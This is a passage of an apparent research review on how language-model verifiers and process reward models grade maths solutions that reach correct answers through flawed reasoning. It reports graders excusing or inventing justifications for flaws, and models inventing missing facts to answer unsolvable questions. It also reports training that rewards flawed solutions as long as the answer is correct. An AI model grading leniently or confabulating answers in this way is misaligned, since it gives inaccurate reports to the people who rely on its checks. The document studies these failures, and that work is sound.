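| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

A verifier that checked only the final answer would accept circular chains as readily as shuffled ones, because both end in the correct answer. These models rejected nearly all of the circular chains, so they must have used more than the final answer.

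The verifiers may have been re-solving the problem and comparing their own intermediate figures with those in the chain. A shuffled chain contains every figure the verifier would expect, and a chain with a missing step contains most of them. A circular chain has few figures to compare, because the instructions to Gemini 3 Flash discouraged arithmetic. A verifier that compared figures would therefore accept the shuffled and incomplete chains and reject the circular ones, which is roughly what happened. This explanation would also fit Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers tend to accept solutions resembling their own.

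One published example looks very much like this. In the problem, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days. The shuffled solution begins by adding 22 and 11 before explaining where either number comes from. GPT-5.4 worked out every value itself and found that each one matched. It called the order "not ideal" and gave the solution a 3.

But the same example supports a more charitable explanation. GPT-5.4 detected that the steps were out of order but treated this as poor presentation rather than bad reasoning. Many teachers might agree, since every calculation is right and a reader can easily put the lines back in order. The prompt said that such a solution should lose marks, so the model failed to follow its instructions, but that is different from failing to check the steps.

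Missing steps are even easier to excuse. In another example, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops without showing 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission, attributed it to the student doing the subtraction mentally, and gave full marks. Full marks would be reasonable under the more lenient rule that Yeadon and colleagues use.

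This disagreement about labels could account for a large part of some scores. A verifier that rejected every chain with circular reasoning or a missing premise, but treated missing and shuffled steps as matters of style, would catch 514 of the 1,001 flawed chains. That is 51.3%, almost exactly GPT-5's score. GPT-5 didn't necessarily grade this way, but its overall score doesn't rule it out.

The same defense doesn't work for o1, which rejected only about 252 chains. Even if all of them had circular reasoning or a missing premise, it would still have accepted more than half of the 514 chains with those flaws.

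Sun and colleagues suggest that the misses may be related to a habit models have when writing solutions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents models that make a mistake in one step and silently correct it in a later one. A model that does this may also repair a solution it is grading, filling in a missing line without treating the omission as a fault. That would explain DeepSeek R1's verdict on Henry's trip, though nobody has shown that the two behaviours share a cause.

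The high scores on circular reasoning also call for some caution, because the circular chains differ from the sound controls in style as well as logic. Sun and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to write them in a confident, verbose and academic tone. A verifier might reject one because it sounds pompous or contains no calculations, rather than because it is circular. Testing verifiers on sound solutions written in the same tone would help separate the effect of style from that of logic.

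Some of the circular chains may also be less circular than intended. In one, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the solution supports its answer of 20 trucks with invented principles. But it also shows that 20 trucks and twice as many cars add up to 60. This is a legitimate check of the answer, and GPT-6 Astra gave the solution a 3 because of it. Sun and colleagues classify the verdict as a rationalization because the student never wrote the equation that GPT-6 Astra credited to them. However, the solution states the equation in words, so the grade looks debatable rather than clearly wrong.

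### When the problem can't be solved

If a question leaves out a necessary premise, such as the number of pens removed, a verifier that solves it from scratch shouldn't reach an answer to compare with the chain's. Successful re-solving therefore doesn't easily explain why a verifier would accept such a chain.

Reasoning models often answer unsolvable questions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one numerical condition from each of 582 GSM8K questions and checked by hand that the questions could no longer be solved. They tested two of the models that later graded VAIR, o1 and DeepSeek R1. The share of questions on which the model identified the missing condition and either declined to answer or asked for more information was 55.7% for o1 and 16.5% for R1. On 58 harder questions from MATH, it was 30.8% for o1 and 3.8% for R1.

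The models often detected the missing information early but continued reasoning. Given only the question "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek R1 generated thousands of tokens and answered 2.

An invented answer leads a re-solver to accept a VAIR chain only if it matches the chain's answer. A random guess seldom will. A match is more likely if the model has memorized the original problem, or if it takes the missing number from the solution it is grading, which still uses that number, and calculates the answer from it.

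An example in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that a model can fill in a missing fact from memory or by a lucky guess. The model has to calculate the saving from buying an appliance through a television advertisement, at three payments of $29.98 plus a $9.99 charge, instead of in a shop. The question can't be answered because it omits the shop's price, but the model gives 6. The advertised price comes to $99.93, so the saving is 6 cents if a shop charges $99.99. The model may have recalled that price or assumed it as a typical one.

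Training that rewards only correct answers can make this habit worse. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 274 problems with missing premises, giving credit for asking for the missing fact, answering in terms of an unknown, or declining to answer. After reinforcement learning on solvable problems alone, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7, while its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7% to 93.9%. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 29.2 to 5.3.

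Sun and colleagues suspect that the same sort of training explains why their models grade poorly, but they did not compare training methods. Tong and colleagues' result makes this explanation more plausible but does not settle the question, because the models they tested answered questions rather than graded solutions.

When a verifier accepts a chain that uses a premise removed from the question, it may have re-solved the problem by remembering the missing fact or taking it from the chain, or it may have read the steps without comparing them carefully with the question. The verdict alone doesn't show which happened. Changing the numbers in a familiar problem before removing the premise would make memory less useful, and asking the verifier to solve the altered question before it sees the chain would prevent it from taking the fact from there.

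### How people compared

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 adults in the United States, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each type. They could use calculators but not AI, and earned a small bonus for each correct response.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solving problems | 80.8% |
| Grading sound solutions | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed solutions with correct answers | 74.5% |
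| Grading flawed solutions with wrong answers | 80.3% |

People graded VAIR solutions 6.3 percentage points less accurately than they solved problems. The gap was much larger for the models, because they solved at least 94.7% of the problems and most of them graded VAIR solutions less accurately than people did. Sun and colleagues call this difference the production-evaluation gap.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming. So the gap also appears with solutions that weren't designed to mislead a verifier that only matches answers.

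Comparing verifiers by the size of the gap can be misleading, however, because the gap depends on how well they solve problems. Claude Fable 5 has a gap of at least 11 points, larger than the human gap, yet it caught 83.4% of the flawed chains while people caught 74.5%. A person who could barely solve the problems might have no gap and still be a poor grader.

People accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions and 25.5% of the flawed ones with correct answers, a chain effect of 57.6 points. That is well above o1's and somewhat above GPT-5's, but below Claude Fable 5's. When a solution was flawed, its answer made little difference to people. They accepted 19.7% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, only 5.8 points less than for those with correct answers.

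This comparison favours people in one respect, because they saw only grade-school problems, from a set of 240 items based on GSM8K. The models' scores also cover competition problems from MATH, which the models graded less accurately. A fair comparison would use the same 240 items for both. The statistical tests also treat each judgment as independent, although each person made several and about ten people judged each item, so the results are probably a little less significant than reported.

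People also had trouble with missing steps, with accuracy that Sun and colleagues describe as close to chance. They may overlook gaps just as models do, or many of them may have seen the gap and not thought it deserved a lower grade. If half of human graders accept a solution, it is hard to be sure that a model that accepts it has made a mistake.

Humans took less time to grade solutions than to solve problems, but on VAIR the models produced more tokens when grading than when solving. Re-solving a problem and comparing the answers should take only slightly more work than solving it, so the extra tokens suggest that the models also spent some effort on the steps, even when they reached the wrong verdict.

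### Process reward models and the order of reading

A PRM might seem better suited to this task, because its developers train it to judge individual steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which caught fewer than half of the erroneous steps in Socratic-PRMBench, accepted 79.3% of the sound chains here. It rejected 67.8% of the VAIR chains and 93.8% of the flawed chains with wrong answers. Its acceptance rates are therefore:

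V(sound, correct) = 79.3%

V(flawed, correct) = 100% − 67.8% = 32.2%

V(flawed, wrong) = 100% − 93.8% = 6.2%

The chain effect is 79.3 − 32.2 = 47.1 points, so the PRM responds to the reasoning. The answer effect on flawed chains appears to be 32.2 − 6.2 = 26.0 points.

Sun and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter version, GenPRM-7B, which is a PRM that writes out a check of each paragraph, and a general decision model called Jev. The four models detected VAIR flaws at rates ranging from 41.6% to 67.8%. The 7B Qwen model caught the most flaws but also accepted the fewest sound chains, so some of its advantage may come from being stricter in general.

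The verifier rejected 91.0% of circular chains, 49.1% of chains with missing steps, and 20.7% of sound chains. Sun and colleagues describe the 49.1% as chance level, but the verifier rejected chains with missing steps more often than sound ones, so it has some ability to detect missing steps, though not much.

It is tempting to explain these failures in the same way as those of the reasoning models and suppose that the correct answer persuaded the PRM to overlook the flaw. The order in which the PRM reads makes that unlikely. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B works through the chain from left to right and scores each step using only the problem, that step and the steps before it:

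s_t = f(x, τ₁, …, τ_t)

Here x is the problem, τ_t is step t and s_t is its score. If the final answer first appears in the last step, τ_L, it can't affect the earlier scores. For example, changing "yes" to "no" at the end of the pen chain doesn't change the score for 12 × 8 = 96.

Sun and colleagues reject a chain if the PRM scores any step below 0.5. A correct answer can't raise the score of an earlier step, so a chain with a failing step is rejected even if its answer is correct. If the PRM accepts a chain with a flaw in the middle, it must have given the flawed step a passing score before it reached the answer.

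The argument has some exceptions. Shuffling can put the answer near the beginning, as in Jake's problem, where the correct final value of 19 appears in the second calculation. Circular chains also often state the answer early. In Henry's problem, the omitted subtraction comes just before the final answer, so the answer appears in the same step that the PRM should reject. The argument is strongest for a missing premise or a step omitted from the middle. It does not apply to Jev, which receives the whole solution before grading it.

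A PRM could also form some expectation of the right answer from reading the problem and use it to judge whether the intermediate figures look plausible. That would be a form of re-solving the problem, but it still wouldn't depend on the answer stated in the chain.

Sun and colleagues suggest two other causes. The PRM may give too little weight to earlier steps and accept any line that is correct on its own. In a shuffled chain, 96 − 20 = 76 is true even if no earlier step has established 96. Or the problem may come from automatically estimated step labels, which depend on the final answer. The study does not test either explanation directly.

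The PRM's 26-point answer effect is misleading. On the wrong-answer controls, its lowest score so far fell below 0.5, on average, before the halfway point of the chain, so it was rejecting many of those chains for their early steps rather than their final answers.

The kinds of error probably explain much of the difference. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong-answer chains under instructions to include a plausible mistake, such as bad arithmetic, a wrong formula or a misreading of the problem. The VAIR chains instead have omissions, reordered lines and unsupported claims. False statements may be easier for a verifier to detect than missing ones, whatever the final answer.

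This problem affects the reasoning models' results too. o1 rejects nearly all the wrong-answer chains but accepts three quarters of the VAIR chains, and the difference may come partly from the answer and partly from the type of flaw. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test with open-weight models by replacing only the answer.

### What the graders wrote

To see how the reasoning models reached their verdicts, Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify what the models wrote while grading. It recorded whether each grader solved the problem independently or traced the solution step by step, and how the grader dealt with the flaw. A grader could miss the flaw completely ("blind endorsement"), notice something odd but invent an excuse for it ("forced rationalization"), or identify the flaw and deduct marks.

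Graders solved the problem themselves on a substantial share of the VAIR chains and also on the wrong-answer chains, but less often on the sound ones. This suggests that re-solving depends at least partly on the chain. A grader may start by following the steps and switch to its own solution when they are hard to follow. Blind endorsement and forced rationalization were common on VAIR but largely disappeared when the answer was wrong, as expected if a correct answer made the graders more lenient. The different types of error in the two sets could also contribute to this.

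Sun and colleagues checked the model's classifications against human labels for 100 examples. The model agreed with the human label on 73% of them for the grading method and 75% for the treatment of the flaw.

People classified 38 of the 100 examples as independent solving and 62 as step tracing. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 47 as independent solving, including 29 of the 38 that people had put in that category and 18 of the 62 that they had not. The resulting 73% agreement is less impressive given that labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree about 51% of the time. The model's classifications are informative, but they probably overstate how often graders re-solved the problem.

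Sun and colleagues' instructions to Claude Haiku 5.5 define independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer and then glossing over the student's steps. A grader that solved the problem first and then checked every step carefully would not fit either category well. Because the definition includes glossing over steps, any association between independent solving and missed flaws is partly a result of the wording.

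It is not always clear whether a grader missed a flaw or excused it. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified GPT-5.4's verdict on Jake's solution as blind endorsement, even though GPT-5.4 had pointed out that the steps were scrambled. Forced rationalization would fit better under the study's definitions.

For the closed models, Sun and colleagues had only the companies' summaries of the reasoning. A summary may leave out a check that the model made, or make a disorganized process look orderly. Partly for this reason, Sun and colleagues also examined and altered the internal activations of open-weight models.

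## Flawed solutions with correct answers that models write unprompted

Sun and colleagues deliberately introduced flaws into the solutions in VAIR, so it contains only the flaws they chose to test. Language models also write flawed solutions with correct answers without being asked to. These solutions contain the mistakes a verifier will face in use, and their wording has no traces of editing.

Natural cases have two disadvantages. They come without a sound version of the same chain, so an experimenter has to compare flawed chains with sound chains for other problems. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so a verifier may do worse on the flawed chains only because the problems are harder. Also, nobody planted the error, so people have to decide where it is, and they often disagree.

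### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Exactly half of the solutions end in the correct answer. A verifier has to identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none.

Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics labelled the solutions. They counted false calculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts as errors, as well as missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. Three annotators labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators gave it the same label, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the sound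 ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones.

The annotators hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions and answers. They told the annotators to check every step anyway, but a person who knows the answer is right may check the steps less carefully, just as a verifier might. If so, the labels miss some errors in solutions with correct answers.

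| Collection | Solutions with correct answers | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

In total, 521 of the 1,700 solutions with correct answers contain an error. The share rises steeply as problems get harder, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on the problems where people most need a verifier.

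### How common these solutions are

Other studies also report high rates, but they use different judges and standards. *MathOlympiadEval*, the dataset in *Right Is Not Enough*, has 146 competition problems with definite answers. Two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, answered 80.1% of them correctly, but human annotators judged only 39.7% of the solutions to be sound. This means 59 of the 117 correct answers had flawed reasoning, including all 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems.

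The annotators were mathematics graduate students with competition experience, and different experts reviewed each label in three rounds. One logical gap or unjustified conclusion was enough to fail a solution. The annotators classified 34.1% of the flawed solutions, including some proofs, as guesses, such as generalizing from a pattern in a few cases. A contest marker would fail such a solution even if it contained no false statement.

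An answer matcher would do badly on this dataset. Of the 88 flawed solutions, 59 have correct answers, so p is 0.67 and the matcher's balanced accuracy would be 1 − p/2, or 0.66.

In the paper's results, 57.7% of the correct answers sampled on problems from OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset, had sound reasoning, so 42.3% had flawed reasoning. The paper's introduction overstates the flawed share by giving it as 57.7%.

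*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the highest estimates for small models. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, and between 50% and 69% of their correct answers came with flawed reasoning. In one illustration, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15. The product is 16, but the model makes a second mistake and writes 12, which is the correct answer to the question.

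In Advani's main count, three language models judged soundness, with no human judges. They scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a chain counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8, so the result depends heavily on the chain's length. A two-step chain with scores of 1 and 0.5 fails because its average is 0.75, while a ten-step chain can pass with one completely wrong step. The judges agreed reasonably well on a sample of 500 steps (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.657), but they could all miss the same kinds of errors.

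Advani reports flawed reasoning behind 55.4% of correct answers on GSM8K, compared with 3.5% in ProcessBench. The two studies share some models. Their prompts and sampling differ, but a gap this large suggests that much of Advani's figure comes from the judges and the scoring rule.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, estimate that 20% to 40% of three models' correct answers to a set of competition problems had flawed reasoning, as judged by another model, Qwen3-32B. They also trained a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed at about 30%. Flawed and sound solutions earned the same reward, so the reward did not directly favor sound ones.

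Mismatches also occur outside mathematics. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a judge model read only the solver's reasoning and scored whether it had understood the concept. This score did not match the correctness of the answer in 38% of 480 evaluations. That figure includes both correct answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with sound understanding, so the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning could be much lower or higher. Scoring understanding is also a looser test than checking steps, because a solver can grasp a concept and still make a bad step.

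*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines the rules that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave with its answers to grid puzzles. With medium effort and puzzles presented as text, 9.2% of o3's correct grids came with an incorrect rule. Another 22.4% came with a rule that was correct but not the intended one, which counts as flawed only if the solver had to find the intended concept rather than any rule that works. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, 33.3% of its correct grids came with an incorrect rule.

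The number of flawed chains is also a poor measure of how serious the flaws are. Yeadon and colleagues found that the main argument failed substantively in only two of their 24 flawed physics chains with correct answers.

### Checking one step at a time

*Right Is Not Enough* also introduces *ParaStepVerifier*, which prompts a language model to check each step separately. Each prompt includes the whole solution and lists types of error to look for, such as guessing and circular reasoning. If any step fails, the verifier rejects the solution.

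The test used all 204 solutions in MathOlympiadEval, including 58 proofs. Its metric is the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions that a verifier rejects with the share of its rejections that are justified.

| Model | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution, error list | Step by step, error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
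| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Both changes usually helped, but for three of the four models, the error list helped more than splitting the solution into steps. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, splitting alone slightly lowered the score.

This F1 score gives no credit for accepting sound solutions, so a verifier can score well by rejecting everything. On the 146 problems with definite answers, doing so would score 75.2. The best score on the IMO solutions was 97.52, which a verifier would also get by rejecting all 62 if 59 were flawed. These results show improvement on a demanding dataset, but calculating a chain effect would require the acceptance rates for sound and flawed solutions.

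### How PRMs did on the 521 chains

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested eleven PRMs on the 521 flawed ProcessBench chains with correct answers. Nine found the error in fewer than half, with average scores from 3.8% to 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues developed the other two themselves. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 53.9%, and the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 58.1%.

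These averages give the seven GSM8K chains as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If every chain counts equally, Skywork-PRM-7B falls from 27.8% to 16.5%, and the 72B Qwen model rises from 58.1% to 65.6%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most PRMs tolerate bad reasoning when the answer is correct. To check this, we can subtract the 521 chains from all the flawed ones in their published figures, which gives each PRM's accuracy on flawed chains with wrong answers. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on flawed chains with correct answers first, then on those with wrong answers.

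| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13% / 19% | 14% / 15% | 15% / 14% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27% / 47% | 14% / 19% | 13% / 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68% / 68% | 48% / 58% | 56% / 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77% / 74% | 63% / 70% | 64% / 65% |

On Omni-MATH, these PRMs did about equally well whether the answer was correct or wrong. On OlympiadBench, they did slightly to moderately worse when the answer was correct. The only large gap was Skywork's on MATH. So the weaker PRMs had trouble with natural errors in general, and a correct answer usually made little difference. We would expect this of a verifier that scores each step before it reaches the answer.

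A PRM can score low here even if it rejects the flawed chains, because ProcessBench gives credit only for naming the right step. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 68% of the sound OlympiadBench chains, so it probably also rejected many of the flawed ones, but at the wrong step.

### Monte Carlo step labels

Several of the weaker PRMs learned from Monte Carlo labels, which developers estimate by counting how many sampled continuations of a step reach the known answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations. If k of them reach the answer, then

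Soft label = k/8

Hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0

Suppose a chain for the pen problem begins with 12 × 8 = 98. Seven of eight continuations subtract 20, get 78 and correctly answer that more than 70 pens are left. The eighth makes another mistake and answers "no". The false step gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1, so the PRM learns to rate it as a good step.

The hard label can mark a false step as correct even when continuations rarely recover from it. If each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The label can also mark a good step as wrong on a hard problem, where a continuation might succeed only 20% of the time. All eight then fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, and the step gets a label of 0. Requiring more successes would catch some false steps but mislabel more good ones,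 and Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell as they raised the threshold.

At the last step, the chain has already stated its answer, so a Monte Carlo label only records whether that answer is correct. An outcome reward model is trained on the same label.

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on labels from three sources. One used Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 solutions, another used an LLM judge's labels for the same solutions, and the third used human labels from PRM800K for about 264,000 solutions. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo PRM accepted only 41.3% of sound chains of reasoning, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This fits the idea that Monte Carlo labeling often marks correct steps on hard problems as errors. On GSM8K, where continuations usually succeed, the Monte Carlo PRM had the best overall score of the three.

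### Best-of-N selection

Developers often evaluate PRMs by best-of-N selection. A model writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the evaluator checks whether the highest-scoring one has the correct final answer. The PRM therefore gets full credit even if it picks a flawed solution, as long as the final answer is correct.

The test can penalize careful checking. Suppose all eight solutions to a problem are flawed and one has the correct answer. An answer matcher with its own correct solution picks that one every time. A perfect step checker rejects all eight, and if it has to choose anyway, it picks at random and gets the correct answer one time in eight.

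Zhang and colleagues' three PRMs ranked in opposite orders on Best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench score. Best-of-8 accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks. The ProcessBench score is the average, over the four collections, of the harmonic mean of the share of flawed chains in which the PRM correctly locates the error and the share of sound chains it accepts.

| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
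|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The best-of-8 results differ by only one point, and choosing the most common of the eight answers, without a PRM, gave 66.2%. The best-of-8 order may therefore be due to chance, while the differences on ProcessBench are much larger. The reversal also isn't a general rule, since a fourth PRM, trained on the older Math-Shepherd set of Monte Carlo labels, came last on both.

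A comparison of two 72-billion-parameter models shows more clearly that best-of-N scores are a poor measure of step checking. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B were almost equally good at choosing answers, scoring 68.9% and 69.3% on best-of-8. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was much better at finding errors, scoring 78.3 on ProcessBench compared with 38.9 for the outcome reward model.

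Zhang and colleagues also found signs that some PRMs work like outcome models. Four of them, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM-7B, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, whereas many natural errors in ProcessBench occur early. The two Qwen PRMs did this much less often on the same solutions. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels also chose answers better when the evaluator used only the last step's score. For PRMs trained on human or LLM-judge labels, multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest worked better.

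### What has changed since

By late 2025, false alarms had become a concern alongside missed errors. Ding and colleagues built *FlawedPositiveBench* from sound and flawed ProcessBench solutions that all have correct answers, so a verifier can't tell them apart by matching answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught most of the flawed solutions but also flagged many sound ones. Ding and colleagues found that such models often flagged sound solutions over trivial matters, such as an unsimplified fraction.

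The problem shouldn't be exaggerated. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the 72B model wrongly rejected about 164 of the 1,179 sound ProcessBench chains and located the error in 342 of the 521 flawed chains with correct answers. At that cutoff, at most a third of the correct-answer chains it rejected were sound.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces Monte Carlo step labels with a measure of how far a step moves a model towards the correct answer. Process reward models trained this way found errors in ProcessBench more accurately than ones trained on Monte Carlo labels. But the new label still depends on the final answer, so a false step that leads towards it could get a good label.

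In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), a new method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the older model still had the best overall score in the comparison, twenty months after its release. Both 2026 papers use ProcessBench scores that combine flawed chains that reach correct answers with those that reach wrong ones, so their reported gains may not apply equally to the 521 flawed chains with correct answers.

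Verifiers also struggle with natural errors in reasoning about code. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 732 reasoning chains for coding tasks, with human labels for whether the reasoning is sound, regardless of whether the final output is correct. Three existing evaluators together missed 709 errors and raised 360 false alarms. If each evaluator scored every chain, they accepted about 63% of the flawed chains and 66% of the sound ones, barely better than chance.

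One of these evaluators, SocREval, uses a form of re-solving: it writes its own reference response and judges the chain against it. GPT-5.2 sorted the evaluators' mistakes by cause, and people who checked a sample found 61 of 65 diagnoses valid. Of the mistakes GPT-5.2 traced to SocREval's reliance on its own reference, 97.3% were missed errors.

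## Changing only the stated answer

An experimenter can measure how much a verdict depends on the stated answer by keeping every step of a solution and replacing only the last line. The flawed solutions that models write on their own don't allow this comparison, because they come without a second version that ends differently. The edit works on solutions with either sound or flawed reasoning, but the results must be interpreted differently in each case.

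### A wrong answer after sound steps

If we change only the stated answer in the sound reasoning chain about the pen from "yes" to "no", both step checkers and answer matchers should reject it. It is therefore more useful to look at where the verifier places the error than at whether it rejects the chain.

Under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a verifier should label each prefix of a chain 0 if it has no errors and 1 if it contains an error. The correct labels are therefore 0, 0, 1 for "96, 76, no" and 1, 1, 1 for "98, 78, no".

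| Verifier | Line blamed in "96, 76, no" | Line blamed in "98, 78, no" |
|---|---|---|
| Step checker | Third | First |
| Answer matcher that blames the answer itself | Third | Third |
| Answer matcher that assumes a mistake in the working | First or second | First or second |

A verifier fails the test if it marks the correct step 12 × 8 = 96 as an error because the final answer is wrong. Marking the last line of the sound chain as the error isn't enough to pass, because an answer matcher may do the same. Zhang and colleagues identified PRMs that often give their lowest score to the final step. Such PRMs would do very well on sound chains with wrong answers, and only flawed chains with the same wrong answer would reveal their bias toward the final step.

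Some verifiers flag sound steps even when the answer is correct, so the experimenter also needs to test the original chains as a baseline. Suppose a verifier flags an earlier step in 4% of sound chains with their correct answers and in 30% of the same chains with wrong answers. Changing the answer has then raised the rate of false flags by 26 percentage points. This comparison is informative only for verifiers that process the whole chain before judging any step, which excludes PRMs that read from left to right.

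A few arXiv searches found no experiment that appends wrong answers to sound reasoning chains and reports which step the verifier blames. Taşaltı and colleagues falsified the final answers of solutions that had reached the correct answer, but their judges gave only one verdict per solution. Yeadon and colleagues provide the closest evidence on which steps verifiers blame. They left the chains unchanged and told the verifiers that a different answer was correct. Of the new flags this produced on sound chains, 82.9% fell on a step before the conclusion. Verifiers could therefore realistically blame the wrong step when only the stated answer is changed, though a wrong answer inside the chain might affect them less than one the experimenter says is correct.

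Chains of this kind also occur without editing. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) includes the error category "Wrong Conclusion from Correct Premises" for cases where a model states sufficient premises but still picks the wrong option. An experimenter could collect natural examples and check whether verifiers treat them like the edited ones.

### Adding one to the answer of a flawed chain

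Sun and colleagues took flawed VAIR chains that an open-weight model had accepted, kept those with whole-number answers, and changed each answer N to N + 1 without changing the reasoning. The share of verdicts that flipped from "correct" to "incorrect" ranged from 50.5% for Qwen3-4B to 87.3% for Qwen3-235B.

A strict step checker would have rejected these chains even before the edit, because their reasoning was already wrong. A perfect answer matcher would have accepted every chain before the edit and rejected every one after it. Qwen3-4B did neither, since it still accepted about half of the chains when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

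The flip rates make the models look more different than they are, because each rate covers only the chains that the model in question had accepted. A rough answer effect for all VAIR chains comes from multiplying the flip rate by the share accepted, which one can estimate from the detection rates for the four kinds of flaw:

| Model | VAIR chains accepted | Verdicts flipped | Answer effect, flawed steps |
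|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | about 43% | 69.8% | about 30 points |
| Qwen3-4B | about 54% | 50.5% | about 27 points |
| Qwen3-235B | about 34% | 87.3% | about 30 points |

This assumes that chains the model had already rejected would stay rejected, and that chains with whole-number answers are typical. If both assumptions hold, the three models depend on the answer to about the same extent. Qwen3-235B has a higher flip rate, but it also accepted fewer chains.

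The design also needs a harmless edit for comparison, such as changing "76" to "76 pens". Every chain starts out accepted, so a verdict can only change to rejection, and a borderline verdict might flip after any edit. A harmless edit would show how often that happens, but Sun and colleagues report no flip rate for one. Harmless edits seem unlikely to flip half of the verdicts or more, but some of the measured effect may come from verdicts that would flip after any edit.

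### Activation patching

Sun and colleagues then made the same change inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at every layer each token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Later layers and later tokens work from these numbers. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another to find out whether they affect the output. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, describe the usual procedure as three runs:

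1. Run the model on one text and save the hidden states of interest.
2. Run it on a slightly different text and record the output.
3. Run it on the second text again, overwrite the chosen hidden states with the saved ones, and see whether the output changes.

Suppose the pen question asks how many pens are left, and the answer is 76. The experimenter runs the verifier on a chain that ends in 77 and saves the hidden states at the answer. The verifier then grades the original chain, which ends in 76, with the saved states substituted at the answer. The text still ends in 76, but the rest of the model receives the hidden states from 77.

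Sun and colleagues patched either all layers at once or only the layer where a probe (a separate classifier) best predicted whether the reasoning was valid.

| Model | Answer replaced in the text | All layers patched | One layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

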